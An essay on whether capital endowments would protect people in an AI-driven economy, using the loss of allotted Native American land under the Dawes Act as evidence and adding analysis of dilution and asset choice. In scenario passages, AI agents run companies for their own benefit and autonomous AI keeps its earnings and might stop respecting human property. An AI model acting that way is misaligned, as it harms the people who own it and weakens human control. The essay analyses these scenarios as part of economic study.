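# Would owning capital protect people in an economy of smarter AI agents? Evidence from the loss of allotted Native American land

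## Why capital endowments are proposed, and how allotted land was lost

A capital endowment is a grant of income-producing property meant to support its recipient for life. Interest in such grants has grown with the prospect of transformative AI, which here means AI that can do most of the work people are now paid to do. Proponents reason that if wages stop covering the cost of living, people who own capital could live on dividends, interest or rent.

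The United States once ran a policy with a similar outline, for very different reasons. From 1887 to 1934, the federal government divided much of the land of Native American tribes into plots and assigned them to individuals. This policy is called allotment. Each plot is also called an allotment, and its recipient an allottee. Officials justified the policy partly by arguing that a family with its own farm would support itself. By the time Congress ended it, most of the allotted land belonged to other people. Allotment is therefore a large historical case in which people held legal title to valuable property, in an economy that others ran, and mostly did not keep it. How relevant the case is to AI depends on the details, starting with which losses fell on individual owners.

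### Wages, capital and control

Most adults live by selling their labor, or live with someone who does. An employer will not for long pay more for an hour of work than the revenue it adds, or more than the price of a substitute that does the job equally well. Today the substitute is usually another person, who also has to pay for food and rent, and this somewhat limits how far wages can fall. An AI system's running costs are for chips and electricity, and they don't depend on what a person needs to live. Once AI can do a job, its running cost caps the wage for that job, and the cap may be below subsistence. Even without mass unemployment, people could then have jobs that don't pay enough to live on.

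This argument is about what could happen. Customers may go on preferring human nurses or musicians, and the cap could stay high as long as chips are scarce. Trammell and Ho (2026), two researchers at the research organization Epoch AI, also describe possibilities in *Controlling the capital after AGI*. They include robotics in artificial general intelligence (AGI). In their harsher case, people who enter the transition with little savings cannot support themselves afterward. In their milder case, many well-paid jobs survive, but the capital share, the part of total income that goes to the owners of assets instead of to workers, rises sharply. Inequality would then depend largely on who owns assets.

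Living on capital also carries a risk that living on wages does not. Suppose someone owns $1 million of shares that pay 4 percent a year. The owner receives $40,000 annually without selling any shares. If the owner sells a tenth of them to get through a bad year, the income drops to $36,000 in every later year. A worker who has a bad year can hope to earn more in the next, but an owner whose labor earns nothing has no wages to replace the lost shares. A single bad sale or successful fraud can therefore do permanent damage.

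Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control over capital each would give ordinary people. Universal basic income, under which the government pays everyone cash, is near the bottom. Citizens control the firms and machines behind that cash only by electing the people who tax and regulate companies doing business in the country. A sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund, gives citizens somewhat more control because the state can also act as a shareholder, and it keeps receiving a company's dividends even if the company moves abroad. Alaska's fund pays dividends to citizens, while Norway's finances public services. Universal basic capital ranks above the fund. It gives each person capital assets of their own, such as shares in an index fund or in AI companies, so citizens collect dividends and vote as shareholders with no official in between. The full scale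 runs from relying on the generosity of the rich to giving citizens devices that could shut down equipment they own.

Trammell and Ho acknowledge that the ranking is rough. A democratically directed state fund that votes a large block of shares aggressively might give citizens more say over companies than millions of small holdings would, especially if the small holdings carry no votes.

The usual argument for giving people control of capital, rather than only an income, is political. A basic income lasts only while the state keeps paying it and companies keep obeying the state, and both become less certain once neither needs anyone's labor. After the Industrial Revolution, workers could strike, and living close together in cities and being able to read helped them organize. This power may have contributed a good deal to democracy and the welfare state. Trammell and Ho think this view may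 be too fatalistic, since every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labor has little market value, above all the elderly. This is a fair point, but present-day transfers are weak evidence about a world in which almost nobody's labor is worth much, because most taxpayers expect to be old one day and most pensioners have relatives in work.

Trammell and Ho offer several possible reasons for the state to hand out capital rather than cash that people could use to buy it. People may save too little or invest badly; concentrated ownership may give a few people undue power over everyone else; and a large investor can do some things more cheaply than many small ones. The first reason is in tension with giving people more control over their capital, because people who would fail to buy capital with cash may also fail to keep capital they are given. More control also brings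 more ways to lose capital. Citizens who own shares outright can sell them unless the law forbids it, but they ordinarily cannot sell their stake in a state fund, because they hold no individual shares in it. Trammell and Ho allow for this when they note that universal basic capital might come with restrictions on sale, and basic income with restrictions on borrowing against future payments. Allotment began with a restriction on sale.

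### The Dawes Act

By the 1880s many tribes lived on reservations, land that treaties, statutes or presidential orders had set aside for them and that each tribe held collectively. Two groups wanted to break up the reservations. The first was a group of eastern reformers who called themselves the Friends of the Indian. Few of them had ever visited a reservation, according to *Allotment and Assimilation*, a chapter of the book *Becoming Nations Again*, and they blamed reservation poverty on a supposed lack of private property. They thought individual farms would turn Native people into self-supporting citizens and dissolve the tribes. They also doubted that the government would hold back settlers for much longer, and hoped individual title would save at least some of the land. The second group wanted the land for settlement, railroads, mining and timber.

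*Property Rights without Transfer Rights* (Dippel, Frye and Leonard, 2020) compares this alliance to the economist Bruce Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists", who both supported laws against Sunday liquor sales, the Baptists on principle and the bootleggers for profit. Historians disagree about which partner led, and E.A. Schwartz reviews their dispute in the Native American Documents Project's *What Were the Results of Allotment?*. Francis Paul Prucha credited the Act to sincere humanitarians, while Frederick Hoxie thought that neither side could have passed it alone. The economist Leonard Carlson instead studied which reservations the government chose to allot. He built one statistical model in which officials acted as guardians and another in which they responded to what non-Indian settlers, speculators and merchants stood to gain, and the second fitted better. Carlson concluded that outside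 interests distorted how the policy was carried out, not that the whole policy was a disguised land grab.

Schwartz doubts that the reformers cared much about farming. At their 1886 conference, someone asked Senator Henry Dawes of Massachusetts, the bill's sponsor, whether allottees would get seed and tools. Dawes replied that he did not know whether Congress would be generous enough. The 48 pages of minutes contain nothing else about promoting Native agriculture.

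In 1880 a minority of the House Committee on Indian Affairs had already warned that the benefits for Native people in an allotment bill were "but the pretext to get at the lands and occupy them". Tribes opposed allotment too, because they expected to lose their governments along with their land. They also rejected its premise. D.W. Bushyhead, principal chief of the Cherokee Nation, told the Americans, "No people are more jealous of the personal right to property than Indians."

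Congress passed the General Allotment Act, or Dawes Act, in February 1887. The act, reproduced in the National Archives' *Dawes Act (1887)*, let the president order allotment on any reservation he considered suitable for farming or grazing. The head of a family received 160 acres (about 65 hectares), a single adult or an orphan 80, and any other child 40, with more where the land was good only for grazing. If someone chose no plot within four years, a federal agent could choose one for them. Gunn notes in *Indian General Allotment Act (Dawes Act) (1887)* that married women received nothing under the original terms. An 1891 amendment gave every adult 80 acres.

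For the first 25 years, the government held legal title to each plot in trust for the sole use and benefit of the allottee or the allottee's heirs. States could not tax this trust land. The allottee could not sell it or pledge it for a debt, and any contract concerning it was void. When the period ended, the government would issue a fee patent, a deed of full ownership free of existing claims. The owner could then sell or mortgage the land, and the state could tax it. The president could extend the trust period, and later laws, most importantly the Burke Act of 1906, allowed officials to end it early.

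The plots often left a large part of a reservation over, which was called "surplus" land. The Act authorized the government to negotiate with the tribe to buy this land and then open it to settlers in farms of up to 160 acres. According to Gunn, the government often paid less than a dollar an acre. The government kept the money in the Treasury at 3 percent interest for the tribe's use, though Congress could spend it on the tribe's "education and civilization".

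A tribe's formal right to refuse to sell its land could give it little protection, as the experience of the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache indicates. These tribes shared a reservation in what is now Oklahoma, and their treaty required three-quarters of their men to consent to any cession of land. A federal commission obtained an agreement in 1892. The tribes then discovered that the commission had given them a fraudulent translation, and they protested in Washington that fewer than three-quarters of their men had consented in any case. Congress still approved the agreement in 1900. When the Kiowa chief Lone Wolf sued, the Supreme Court held in 1903 that the matter was for Congress to decide, not judges.

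In 1928 the Meriam Report, a study for the Secretary of the Interior, found that allotment had contributed to the tribes' economic hardship. The Indian Reorganization Act of 1934 ended further allotment and kept the remaining trust plots in trust indefinitely.

### Surplus land and lost allotments

Native communities lost roughly 90 million acres between 1887 and 1934, as their holdings fell from 138 million acres to 48 million. Accounts of allotment often summarize its result with this total, which the Department of the Interior also uses. But the total is very misleading as evidence on whether individuals manage to keep property, because most of those 90 million acres never belonged to an individual allottee.

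Some of the annual records show this because they list allotted and tribal land separately. The table's data for 1887 to 1920 come from Butler and Gutmann's *Land under the jurisdiction of the Bureau of Indian Affairs*, and its data for 1934 come from the official count in Wilson's *Indian Land Problems*.

| Year | All Indian land (million acres) | Individual allotments | Tribal land |
|---|---|---|---|
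| 1887 | 136.4 | not listed | 136.4 |
| 1900 | 84.6 | 6.7 | 77.9 |
| 1910 | 72.1 | 31.1 | 41.1 |
| 1920 | 72.7 | 37.2 | 35.5 |
| 1934 | 52.1 | 17.6 | 34.3 |

Between 1887 and 1900, the total of tribal and allotted land fell by about 52 million acres. Bad bargains by individual owners cannot explain that drop, because individuals did not yet own the land that was lost. In 1900 allottees held fewer than 7 million acres, and the earliest trust periods under the Dawes Act still had twelve years to run. Over the next decade tribal land shrank by another 37 million acres, but allotted land grew by about two-thirds of that amount. After 1920 tribal land hardly changed, while allotted land fell by more than half.

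So about 64 million acres were lost before 1910, mostly by tribes, and about 20 million after 1920, mostly by individuals. The Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History* divides the loss by type, with 60 million acres that tribes ceded outright or that the government bought as surplus, and 27 million lost through the later laws that allowed allotted land to leave trust. The Native Lands Advocacy Project's *The General Allotment Act of 1887 Crippled Native Agriculture for Generations* divides the 60 million further, into about 38 million acres of cessions and 22 million that stayed within reservations but went to homesteaders. Both organizations campaign for the recovery of Native land, but their figures roughly agree with the official table. The parts add up to 87 million acres instead of 90, and the records hardly allow a closer match.

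The records also have more serious faults. Butler and Gutmann's total for 1921 is identical to the tribal figure for 1920, which would mean that half of all Indian land disappeared within a year. The original reports evidently left out allotments. The usual total for 1934 is 48 million acres, but Wilson's is 52 million. The allotment column also rises until 1920, although by then many owners held fee patents and some had lost their land, so it may include plots that were no longer in trust. The size of the individual losses is more certain than their timing.

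The owners of allotted land lost more than half of this endowment within 47 years, although for much of that time the law forbade most of them to sell. Fitzpatrick (2021), in *Tribal Land and Ownership Statuses*, a report for Congress, puts the loss at nearly two-thirds by the end of the period. Gunn estimates that the government allotted about 41 million acres, and the foundation's figure of 27 million acres lost is 66 percent of that. Subtracting the 17.6 million acres that Wilson still found in allotments in 1934 from Gunn's total gives a loss of 57 percent.

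Owners most commonly lost their plots by selling them, but the sale often followed other troubles. McMillen (2025) describes owners who mortgaged their land to pay the taxes on it, then defaulted on the loan while further taxes accrued. Some sold the land to pay off the mortgage and escape more taxes, and others lost it in a tax sale. Collier (1934), in *Indians At Work*, counted 150,000 Native people who had become landless since 1887. He had reason to stress the damage because he was campaigning for the bill that ended allotment, but as Commissioner of Indian Affairs he was also well placed to know its extent.

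The tribes would not necessarily have kept all their land without allotment. Schwartz found that 47 reservations and other units not yet allotted by 1904 had also lost more than 37 percent of their land since 1887. Collier asserted nearly the opposite, that reservations which escaped allotment had as much land in 1934 as sixty years before, and frequently more. These claims can both be true if the reservations that were losing land were allotted after 1904, and the ones that escaped allotment had land that few people wanted. Either way, common title alone did not stop the government from taking land, and allotment added a second way to lose it, through the individual owner.

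### What carries over to an economy of AI agents

The danger to an AI-era endowment resembles this second kind of loss. Allottees had valid title. Dippel and colleagues treat the title to trust plots as fully secure, and a fee patent gave an allottee the same ownership that a white settler had. Allottees nonetheless lost a great deal of land through signed deeds and tax sales, which presuppose an owner. A proposal for universal basic capital that guarantees each citizen real ownership of the shares therefore meets a condition that allotment also met.

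The other parties to these transactions usually knew more about them than the Native owners did. In 1887, by the Indian Office's count, little more than 10 percent of Native people spoke English, the language of the deeds, and by 1920 the proportion was still only about 40 percent. Outsiders also set the taxes, ran the courts and decided when protection should end, so an owner with a grievance had to take it to them. Citizens who own shares in an economy where AI agents negotiate, draft contracts and manage funds could be in a similar position, with valid title to their shares but dependent on markets and institutions that they neither run nor fully understand.

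Allottees resemble people in an economy of smarter AI agents because they were at a disadvantage in power, language, law and information, which can harm able people too. The comparison does not imply that Native Americans were less intelligent, and the evidence is against that reading. Native farming was growing before allotment. On 18 of the 33 reservations that Carlson studied, cultivated land per person increased by more than 10 percent a year. Schwartz argues that allottees who did not farm were often making a rational decision about land that would not be profitable, and that allottees did roughly as well as white homesteaders. The Comanche leader Quanah Parker, a successful businessman, hired an attorney for the negotiations of 1892 and raised the price of the surplus land by $500,000, but he could not stop Congress from approving the agreement over the tribes' protests.

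Allotment differed greatly from a modern endowment, and some of the differences made it harsher than an endowment need be. The land already belonged to the tribes, and the government imposed the division on them and acquired much of the remainder in the same operation. An AI endowment would presumably add to what people own, and its founders would want it to last. Many supporters of allotment wanted the tribes to disappear. Theodore Roosevelt praised the Act in 1901 as "a mighty pulverizing engine to break up the tribal mass". Racism shaped both the policy's aims and its administration. In 1917 the Office of Indian Affairs treated descent as a measure of skill with money. It decided to give able-bodied adults of less than half Indian ancestry full control of their property as far as the law allowed, while it investigated others one by one. *Allotment and Assimilation* reports that some white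 men kidnapped owners and forced them to sign away their plots. A country that endowed all its citizens, including the majority, would start from much better politics. For these reasons, the loss of two-thirds does not predict what would happen under universal basic capital.

It is not an upper limit either. The human buyers of allotted land had to find each owner and arrange each sale, and an owner could in principle learn what they knew about prices and deeds. AI agents could make offers to millions of shareholders at once and fit each offer to its target, and owners might not be able to close the gap in knowledge however much they studied. But the owners might also have AI advisers, while few allottees had even an honest lawyer. It seems unwise to guess which effect would be larger. The history is more useful for showing how owners with good title lose their property than for estimating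 how likely such losses are. It is also a history of land, in plots of fixed size and location that were often too dry to plow, whereas most of the AI proposals would give people claims on companies.

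## Choosing an asset that keeps pace with the economy

An endowment can fail its owner even if nobody takes it away. Many allotments were poor farmland from the day the government assigned them. People who write about AI worry more about an asset that starts out productive but falls behind an economy growing far faster than today's. Anyone designing an endowment has to address both dangers when choosing the asset, before deciding whether owners may sell it.

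### The quality of allotted land

The Dawes Act set plot sizes without regard to soil, except for allowing extra acres of grazing land. Yet every year the Indian Office published each reservation's population and an estimate of its tillable land. Schwartz compared these figures for the Native American Documents Project and found that on most reservations the Act's formula called for far more land than could be plowed. Schwartz also checked 29 allotments on the Siletz Reservation in Oregon, about 2,320 acres in all, against modern zoning maps. The maps class only about 340 of those acres as suitable for agriculture and about 1,620 as forest. Zoning is an imperfect guide to what a farmer could have grown in the 1890s, but even today almost nobody there grows crops for market.

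Even on good soil, a new farmer would have needed a plow, seed, animals and food to last until the first harvest. Allottees could not borrow against trust land to buy these things. In September 1887, with the Act already in force, Senator Dawes told the reformers' annual conference that the government should give each man a small house, a plow and a rake, and show him how to use them. C.C. Painter of the Indian Rights Association pointed out that Dawes had not said who would teach the men, then went on to discuss managing the money from land sales.

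The results up to 1904 varied greatly with the land. On 13 allotted reservations and similar units where the plots covered less than the estimated tillable area, the cultivated acreage almost doubled after 1887 and the grain harvest more than tripled. On 28 others, where the plots covered about three times the tillable area, the cultivated acreage fell by more than a sixth and the grain harvest by almost half. The number of cattle on those 28 rose by half, however, so some owners evidently found raising cattle a better use of dry land than growing crops.

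It is harder to tell whether allotment helped or hurt Native farming overall. Carlson concluded from census figures and the Meriam Report that it slowed Native people in both accumulating farm capital and learning to farm. But the Indian Office's totals, which leave out five large nations in Oklahoma, show Native farmers raising about 9 bushels of grain per person in 1887 and 15 in 1904, though Schwartz warns that some agents sent in the previous year's numbers. Both findings may be right, since farming could have grown, but more slowly than it would have without allotment. By 1920 Native farmers were cultivating about 740,000 acres of allotted land, roughly 2 percent of the total in allotments. Allotments of equal acreage differed greatly in value, and hardly anyone could have made a living by farming some of them.

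### The arithmetic of dilution

A productive asset can still lose ground. Dilution is a fall in an owner's share of total wealth, even if the owner's wealth grows in absolute terms. Suppose that people's wealth earns a return of r per year and that they spend a fraction c of it each year. Their wealth then grows at the rate r − c. If total wealth grows at the rate g, along with the economy, their share after t years is

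s(t) = s(0) exp(−(g − r + c)t)

where s(0) is the share they start with and exp is the exponential function, which describes continuous compounding. The share falls whenever g is larger than r − c.

For example, an owner with $1 million who lives on $40,000 a year has a c of 4 percent. If AI raises the economy's growth to 30 percent a year and the owner's return to 29 percent, the owner's wealth grows at 25 percent a year and doubles in under three years. But it grows 5 percentage points more slowly than the economy, so the owner's share of total wealth halves in about 14 years, when the owner is 32 times richer and the economy is 64 times larger.

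Poor investing explains one of those five points, and spending explains the other four. Total wealth grows at the average return minus the average rate of spending, so an owner loses share by earning less than the average owner or by spending at a higher rate. People who live on their capital have to spend some of it, but a firm run by AI agents could reinvest nearly everything it earns. In that case, the human share would shrink even if people earned the average return, unless somebody kept adding to the endowment.

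### Millidge's argument

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks the return on capital owned by people would also be well below the average. Millidge (2025) argues in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* that people would lose their dominant share of the economy even if they owned all the capital at the start and the transition was peaceful.

One reason is that the most valuable kinds of capital change. Before the Industrial Revolution, capital was mostly farmland. Factories and railways later earned more than farms, and their owners could keep building more. AI may likewise create new assets that nobody can buy today.

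The usual answer is to buy an index fund, which holds shares in many companies. Millidge replies that such funds mainly hold established companies, whereas most of the growth in an economic upheaval comes from new ones. Some new companies also need so little outside money that a founder can start with a small loan, reinvest the profits and never have to sell a stake.

Millidge's next reason is that even if people owned all the computing hardware, they might not be able to bargain for all the gains from renting it to independent AI agents. They would have to charge each agent the most it could afford to pay. Economists call this perfect price discrimination, and it requires knowing what the hardware is worth to every customer. If an owner charges $100 for computing time without knowing that the agent can earn $130 with it, the agent keeps $30 and can invest it. Landlords in a farming economy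 came close to taking everything because harvests were fairly predictable, but they had much less idea what a factory would earn on the same site.

Finally, managers can run a company partly for their own benefit because shareholders know less than they do and have less time for any one company. Millidge expects this to get worse when the managers are AI agents that work faster than their shareholders and in industries the shareholders barely understand. People might then lose practical control of companies long before they lose their shares.

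These are good reasons to expect a leak, but the argument depends on how large it is. Millidge says that even a leak of 1 percent to newcomers in each round of investment would shrink the original owners' share geometrically. It would, but extremely slowly. If newcomers capture a fraction λ of all new wealth, the original owners' share halves after 1/λ doublings of the economy. At 1 percent, that takes 100 doublings, which would make the economy about 10³⁰ times larger. But Millidge guesses that incumbents in real economies probably capture less than half of new value. If they captured exactly half, their share would halve after two doublings, or in under five years at 30 percent growth.

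### The fate of the landed aristocracy

Millidge's main historical evidence is the decline of the European aristocracy. Around 1750, landowners held most of the capital and dominated politics. Within one or two centuries they had become a minor force in most industrial countries, even though industry needed enormous investment and they had seemed ideally placed to own the new economy. According to a Lowy Institute commentary, farmland was already a relatively small part of national capital by 1910.

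Some of Millidge's readers drew the opposite lesson, because the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich on average. Others answered that this counts only the survivors. Britain had 168 English and 154 Scottish peers in 1707, while nobles made up perhaps 1 percent of the French population before the Revolution and 7 or 8 percent of the Spanish. Most of their descendants do not live on rents today. But many noble families lost their estates through revolution, conquest or land reform. Nobody in the exchange had figures for what happened to a typical landed family, so we can't tell how much of the decline came from the economy outgrowing their land and how much from the land being seized.

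The comparison with aristocrats does support a narrower claim, that owning the main asset of an old economy doesn't guarantee any particular share of a new one. Aristocrats who wanted to keep pace had to move money out of land, and some did become industrialists. Legal arrangements that kept an estate in the family protected heirs from a spendthrift parent, but also made it harder to move that money. The comparison also gives little reason to expect poverty. Millidge grants that many descendants of aristocrats live better than their ancestors did, with modern medicine and easier travel, and thinks people could fare similarly in an AI economy.

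### The case that existing capital will matter more

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect owners of capital to do extremely well. The economist Thomas Piketty claimed that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think this was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands gets little use from a third hammer, so accumulating more capital lowered its return and raised wages. But once machines can do all the work, they argue, extra machines no longer need extra workers. Capital then receives nearly all income, and the people who own it at the transition, or their heirs, end up owning almost everything.

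In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht explains that the effect of capital accumulation on capital's share of income depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms switch between labor and capital as their relative prices change. If the elasticity is above one, capital's share rises as capital accumulates. Most estimates put it well below one. Trammell and Patel accept this, and cite a review of 2,419 estimates that supports it for the United States, but they argue that full automation would change the elasticity. Past estimates cannot show whether it would, because they all come from economies in which firms needed workers.

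Christiano argued earlier, in *Machine intelligence and capital*, that the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago had little predictable effect on the world today, but that the distribution shortly after human-level AI arrives could matter for a very long time. The blogger Scott Alexander discusses one way this could happen in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (2025). If everyone has an equally good AI adviser, everyone earns the same return, and relative wealth stops changing. Alexander lists many reasons to doubt this prediction, including taxes and large families. Another reason, which follows from the formula, is that equal returns preserve shares only among people who spend at equal rates.

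Trammell and Patel disagree with Millidge mostly about who would own the proceeds of an AI agent's work. In the Industrial Revolution the newcomers were people, and they kept part of what their skill produced. Trammell and Patel expect this source of new fortunes to disappear when entrepreneurs are AI agents that people own as capital. One of Millidge's readers reached a similar conclusion: if people can build AI that reliably serves them, then those who hold most of the capital also have most of the best managers working for them. Almost none of the proceeds would then go to anyone but the owners of capital. This requires the law to keep treating AI agents as property, and owners to be able to tell whether their agents are really serving them. Trammell and Patel largely take both for granted. Millidge sees little commercial reason to build fully independent agents, but expects some to appear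 anyway, through mistakes, malice or a gradual increase in autonomy.

The owners of a small endowment would fall behind AI agents if Millidge is right, and behind richer people if Trammell and Patel are right. Between 1980 and 2010, the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones, which Piketty attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments. Small owners also cannot safely take the same risks, because they may need the money for food. Trammell and Patel advise people who want to catch up with the very rich to invest aggressively, but add that most who try will probably go bust.

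### A human economy beside a faster one

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models what dilution by AI owners might look like. In the model, output comes from physical capital, such as chips and robots, and thinking, which either people or AI can do. Neither is much use without the other. While some essential tasks still need people, human thinking is the bottleneck and wages remain a substantial share of income. Once AI can do every essential task, software can be copied to all the available hardware, so hardware becomes the bottleneck. In the long run, physical capital's share of income approaches 100 percent.

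In one scenario described by Growiec and colleagues, autonomous AI begins to keep its own earnings and respects human property. People and AI both accumulate capital. The human economy keeps operating but looks stagnant beside the AI economy, and the share of capital that people own shrinks toward zero. Inequality among people may even decline. Growiec and colleagues warn that two economies on one planet could still come into conflict over land, energy and minerals, and that AI might then stop respecting human property.

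The model largely assumes that the human share vanishes. It does not work out how much each side would save, and in this scenario human-owned capital stays in the slower economy, working with human thinking. If people could buy stakes in the faster economy, their share need not vanish. An endowment would therefore need access to the faster economy. So would a country whose companies are not at the frontier of AI. Growiec and colleagues point out that it makes no difference to its citizens whether the gains go to foreigners or to autonomous AI. A fund that holds only domestic shares would miss those gains in both cases.

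### When a smaller share does harm

Someone who is 32 times richer may not care that their share of the economy has halved. This is reasonable for manufactured goods, because if the price of a meal or a medicine stays the same, they can buy 32 times as much of it.

But if everyone in the economy bids for a fixed supply of land and energy, land and energy prices can rise as fast as the economy grows. In the example, they would rise 64-fold in 14 years, and the owner could afford only half as much land and energy as before. Suppose $10,000 of the owner's initial $40,000 budget goes to the land and energy the household uses, directly or through the goods it buys. Suppose also that other prices stay constant and the household keeps using the same amount of land and energy.

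| Year | Annual budget | Cost of land and energy | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| 14 | $1.3 million | $0.7 million | $0.7 million |
| 24 | $16.1 million | $13.4 million | $2.7 million |
| 28 | $43.9 million | $44.5 million | nothing |

The household has more left over every year for 24 years, but four years later it cannot pay for its land and energy. An owner who watched only the account balance, or even the standard of living it bought, would get very little warning.

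The example is deliberately severe. People would economize, and energy supply can expand a lot before reaching any limit. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources account for about 5 percent of world income, with few signs of an increase. If these resources initially took 5 percent of the household's budget instead of 25, the household would run out of money after about 60 years. Cheap land is also plentiful for now, since the price of a median American house buys more than 400 acres of Montana pasture. But a constant 5 percent share would not by itself keep land affordable. If the economy grows 64-fold and a fixed stock of land keeps earning the same percentage of total income, the rent on each acre also grows 64-fold.

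A falling share also reduces owners' power. With a smaller fraction of the shares, they have fewer of the votes in companies and less money than others to influence the laws that protect their property.

### Comparing the possible assets

Land is the obvious protection against rising land prices, because the owner gains from the same increase that hurts a tenant. Alexander expects anything in fixed supply, including land on Earth, to soar in value if humanity expands into space. But location determines most of a plot's value, and nobody knows which locations will be valuable in an AI economy. The poorest half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes. Trammell and Patel think a cheap house is less suited to benefit from automation than almost any other asset. Much of its value comes from an aging building or from being near other people, and neither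 helps to make chips or robots. Owning a home does at least protect a family against higher rent. As an investment, a small stake in many kinds of land would be safer than the single plot that allottees received.

Shares in AI companies could be a poor choice, even though they are the most direct claim on the boom. The companies that develop a new technology often receive only a small part of its benefits. Railways did more for the people who shipped goods on them than for their own shareholders, and Alexander notes that IBM and Yahoo did not end up dominating computing and the internet. In the model by Growiec and colleagues, income from AI software may rise sharply for a while, but its share of the economy eventually falls toward zero as hardware becomes the scarce input. *Keeping capital is the challenge*, an essay on investing before and after artificial general intelligence, similarly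 predicts that competition will cut the profits of AI laboratories but not those of chipmakers, mining companies and power plants. Alexander is less sure about chipmakers such as Nvidia, whose main contribution is design work that a superintelligent AI could also do. Because these sources disagree about which part of the industry will profit, an endowment for a whole population should not depend on any single part.

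A broad index fund avoids that bet, which is why Alexander prefers it. But it leaves out private firms, which according to Trammell and Patel held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and 19 percent by 2025. Much of the value of these firms lies in technology that outsiders find hard to assess, so small investors are reluctant to pay full price for their shares. If the private 19 percent earned 10 percentage points more per year than the rest, a fund with only public companies would trail the average by about 2 points a year. That gap is moderate, and public companies narrow it by owning stakes in private ones. Trammell and Ho suggest that a sovereign wealth fund, as a single large investor, might get into private deals that are closed to small owners. Of the assets people could hold in their own names, a worldwide index fund still seems the best core holding. Its dividends should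 rise with automation even if share prices fall for a time, though the fall would hurt anyone who had to sell.

Computing capacity looks attractive if hardware is going to be the bottleneck, but a particular chip is a bad endowment because it loses value quickly. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, lose 30 percent of their value each year, against an older rule of thumb of 5 to 10 percent for capital in general. At that rate, a chip would keep about 17 percent of its value after five years. To maintain the value of their holdings, owners would have to spend most of their rental income on new chips, and people who needed the money for food might not. Owners also need electricity, maintenance and customers, much as an allottee needed a plow and seed. A claim on a fixed percentage of all computing capacity, including future capacity, would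 avoid the problem of aging chips, but somebody would have to be obliged to keep supplying that share.

Claims on tax revenue come closest to keeping pace with the whole economy. A fixed percentage of a broad tax on capital would cover private companies and companies that do not exist yet. It could even cover capital belonging to AI agents, if the state could tax them. But the choice of tax matters. Growiec and colleagues expect a tax on AI use to become irrelevant in the long run, as software's share of income shrinks. Natural resources earn roughly 5 percent of income, so a tax on them cannot raise more than that. A capital tax has a larger base, but Trammell and Patel think automation would make that base easier to move abroad, because robots can work anywhere and rapid growth lets investors shift their holdings quickly. At a 5 percent return, an investor who starts with equal holdings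 in two countries and puts all new investment into one needs most of a decade to have twice as much there as in the other. At a 100 percent return, it takes a year or less.

Payments funded by taxes also need the right index. If the law fixes them in dollars, they soon become trivial in a booming economy. Growiec and colleagues expect owners of capital to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than the owners' income, whereas a stake in the capital grows without a new vote. But a tax claim brings in new money every year, and recipients can spend all of it without shrinking the next payment. Someone who spends the dividends from a one-time grant of shares will own a smaller share of the economy later than if they had reinvested them.

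## Deciding whether and when owners may sell

An asset that grows with the economy supports its owner only while the owner still has it. To make owners keep their land, the Dawes Act forbade its sale for 25 years. Congress began making exceptions after 15 years, and by 1916 officials were lifting the ban for owners who had asked them not to. The government tried several rules that might be considered for shares today, including a fixed waiting period, a test of the owner's ability, and permission to sell on request.

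### How the government loosened the ban

An early exception, from 1902, let heirs sell inherited allotments if the Secretary of the Interior approved. Many families had more land than they could use and no money to farm it, and selling one plot could in principle pay for improving another. By about 1912, heirs had sold 874,000 acres at an average of $15 an acre. The Commissioner of Indian Affairs, who ran the Indian Office, conceded that the first sales had largely failed to serve this purpose.

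The Burke Act of 1906 extended release to living allottees. It let the Secretary issue a fee patent at any time to an owner he considered "competent and capable of managing his or her affairs" (a competency finding). *Bordeaux v. Hunt* (Porter, 1985), a federal court ruling on land lost under the Act, found that Congress wanted, among other things, to stop passing special laws for individual owners who sought patents. The Act did not define competence or say that the owner had to request a patent. Laws of the same period for the Kaw, the Osage and some other tribes did require a request. For about ten years the Act's silence on requests made little difference, because the Indian Office normally waited for applications.

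Congress also released land without examining individual owners. A 1906 law lifted the restrictions for all adults of mixed ancestry on the White Earth Reservation in Minnesota. In May 1908, another act made saleable about 8 million of the 15.7 million acres allotted to members of the "Five Tribes" of Oklahoma (the Cherokee, Chickasaw, Choctaw, Creek and Seminole). Among all other tribes, a decade of individual decisions on patents and sales had freed only 1.7 million of 17 million acres by about 1912. A legislature can therefore bypass even a careful procedure for releasing owners one at a time.

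The Indian Office decided individual applications carelessly at first. In 1907 and 1908, it approved 2,676 of 2,744 on the word of the superintendent, the federal official in charge of a reservation. It then investigated and found that at least 60 percent of the recipients had sold their land and soon spent the proceeds. In response, it drew up 33 questions about applicants' competence. The Commissioner of Indian Affairs reported that refusals rose from 68 in 1908 to 836 in 1909. By about 1912, the Commissioner was reporting that the failure rate had dropped to about 30 percent. Stricter screening probably helped, but the improvement may be smaller than it looks, because owners who received patents in 1911 or 1912 had little time by then to lose anything.

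This caution ended under Franklin Lane, who became Secretary of the Interior in 1913 and wanted to end federal supervision of Native people quickly. In 1915 he began sending out competency commissions, small teams of officials who looked for owners to release, and the next year the department stopped requiring owners to apply. The 1917 policy that treated ancestry as a measure of skill with money also granted patents to graduates of government schools from the age of 21 if they had "demonstrated competency". In 1919 the department extended the presumption of competence to adults of exactly half Indian ancestry. Lane's successor, John Barton Payne, abolished the commissions in November 1920, after reports that owners were selling their land and quickly spending the money.

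### How a competency commission worked

A commission consisted of one or two traveling officials and the local superintendent. According to *Competency Commissions and Indian Land Policy, 1913-1920* (McDonnell, 1981), they went through a list of the reservation's residents, questioned the owners, visited their homes and sent the Secretary the names of those they judged competent. They looked mainly for literacy and self-support, but they had no formal literacy test and applied the criteria differently from one another. John Wise told a House committee that an ordinary case took 15 to 30 minutes, and that on rare occasions he had heard 20 to 25 cases in a day. He did not require any education, and he did not know what happened to the people he approved because the Indian Office kept no record of them.

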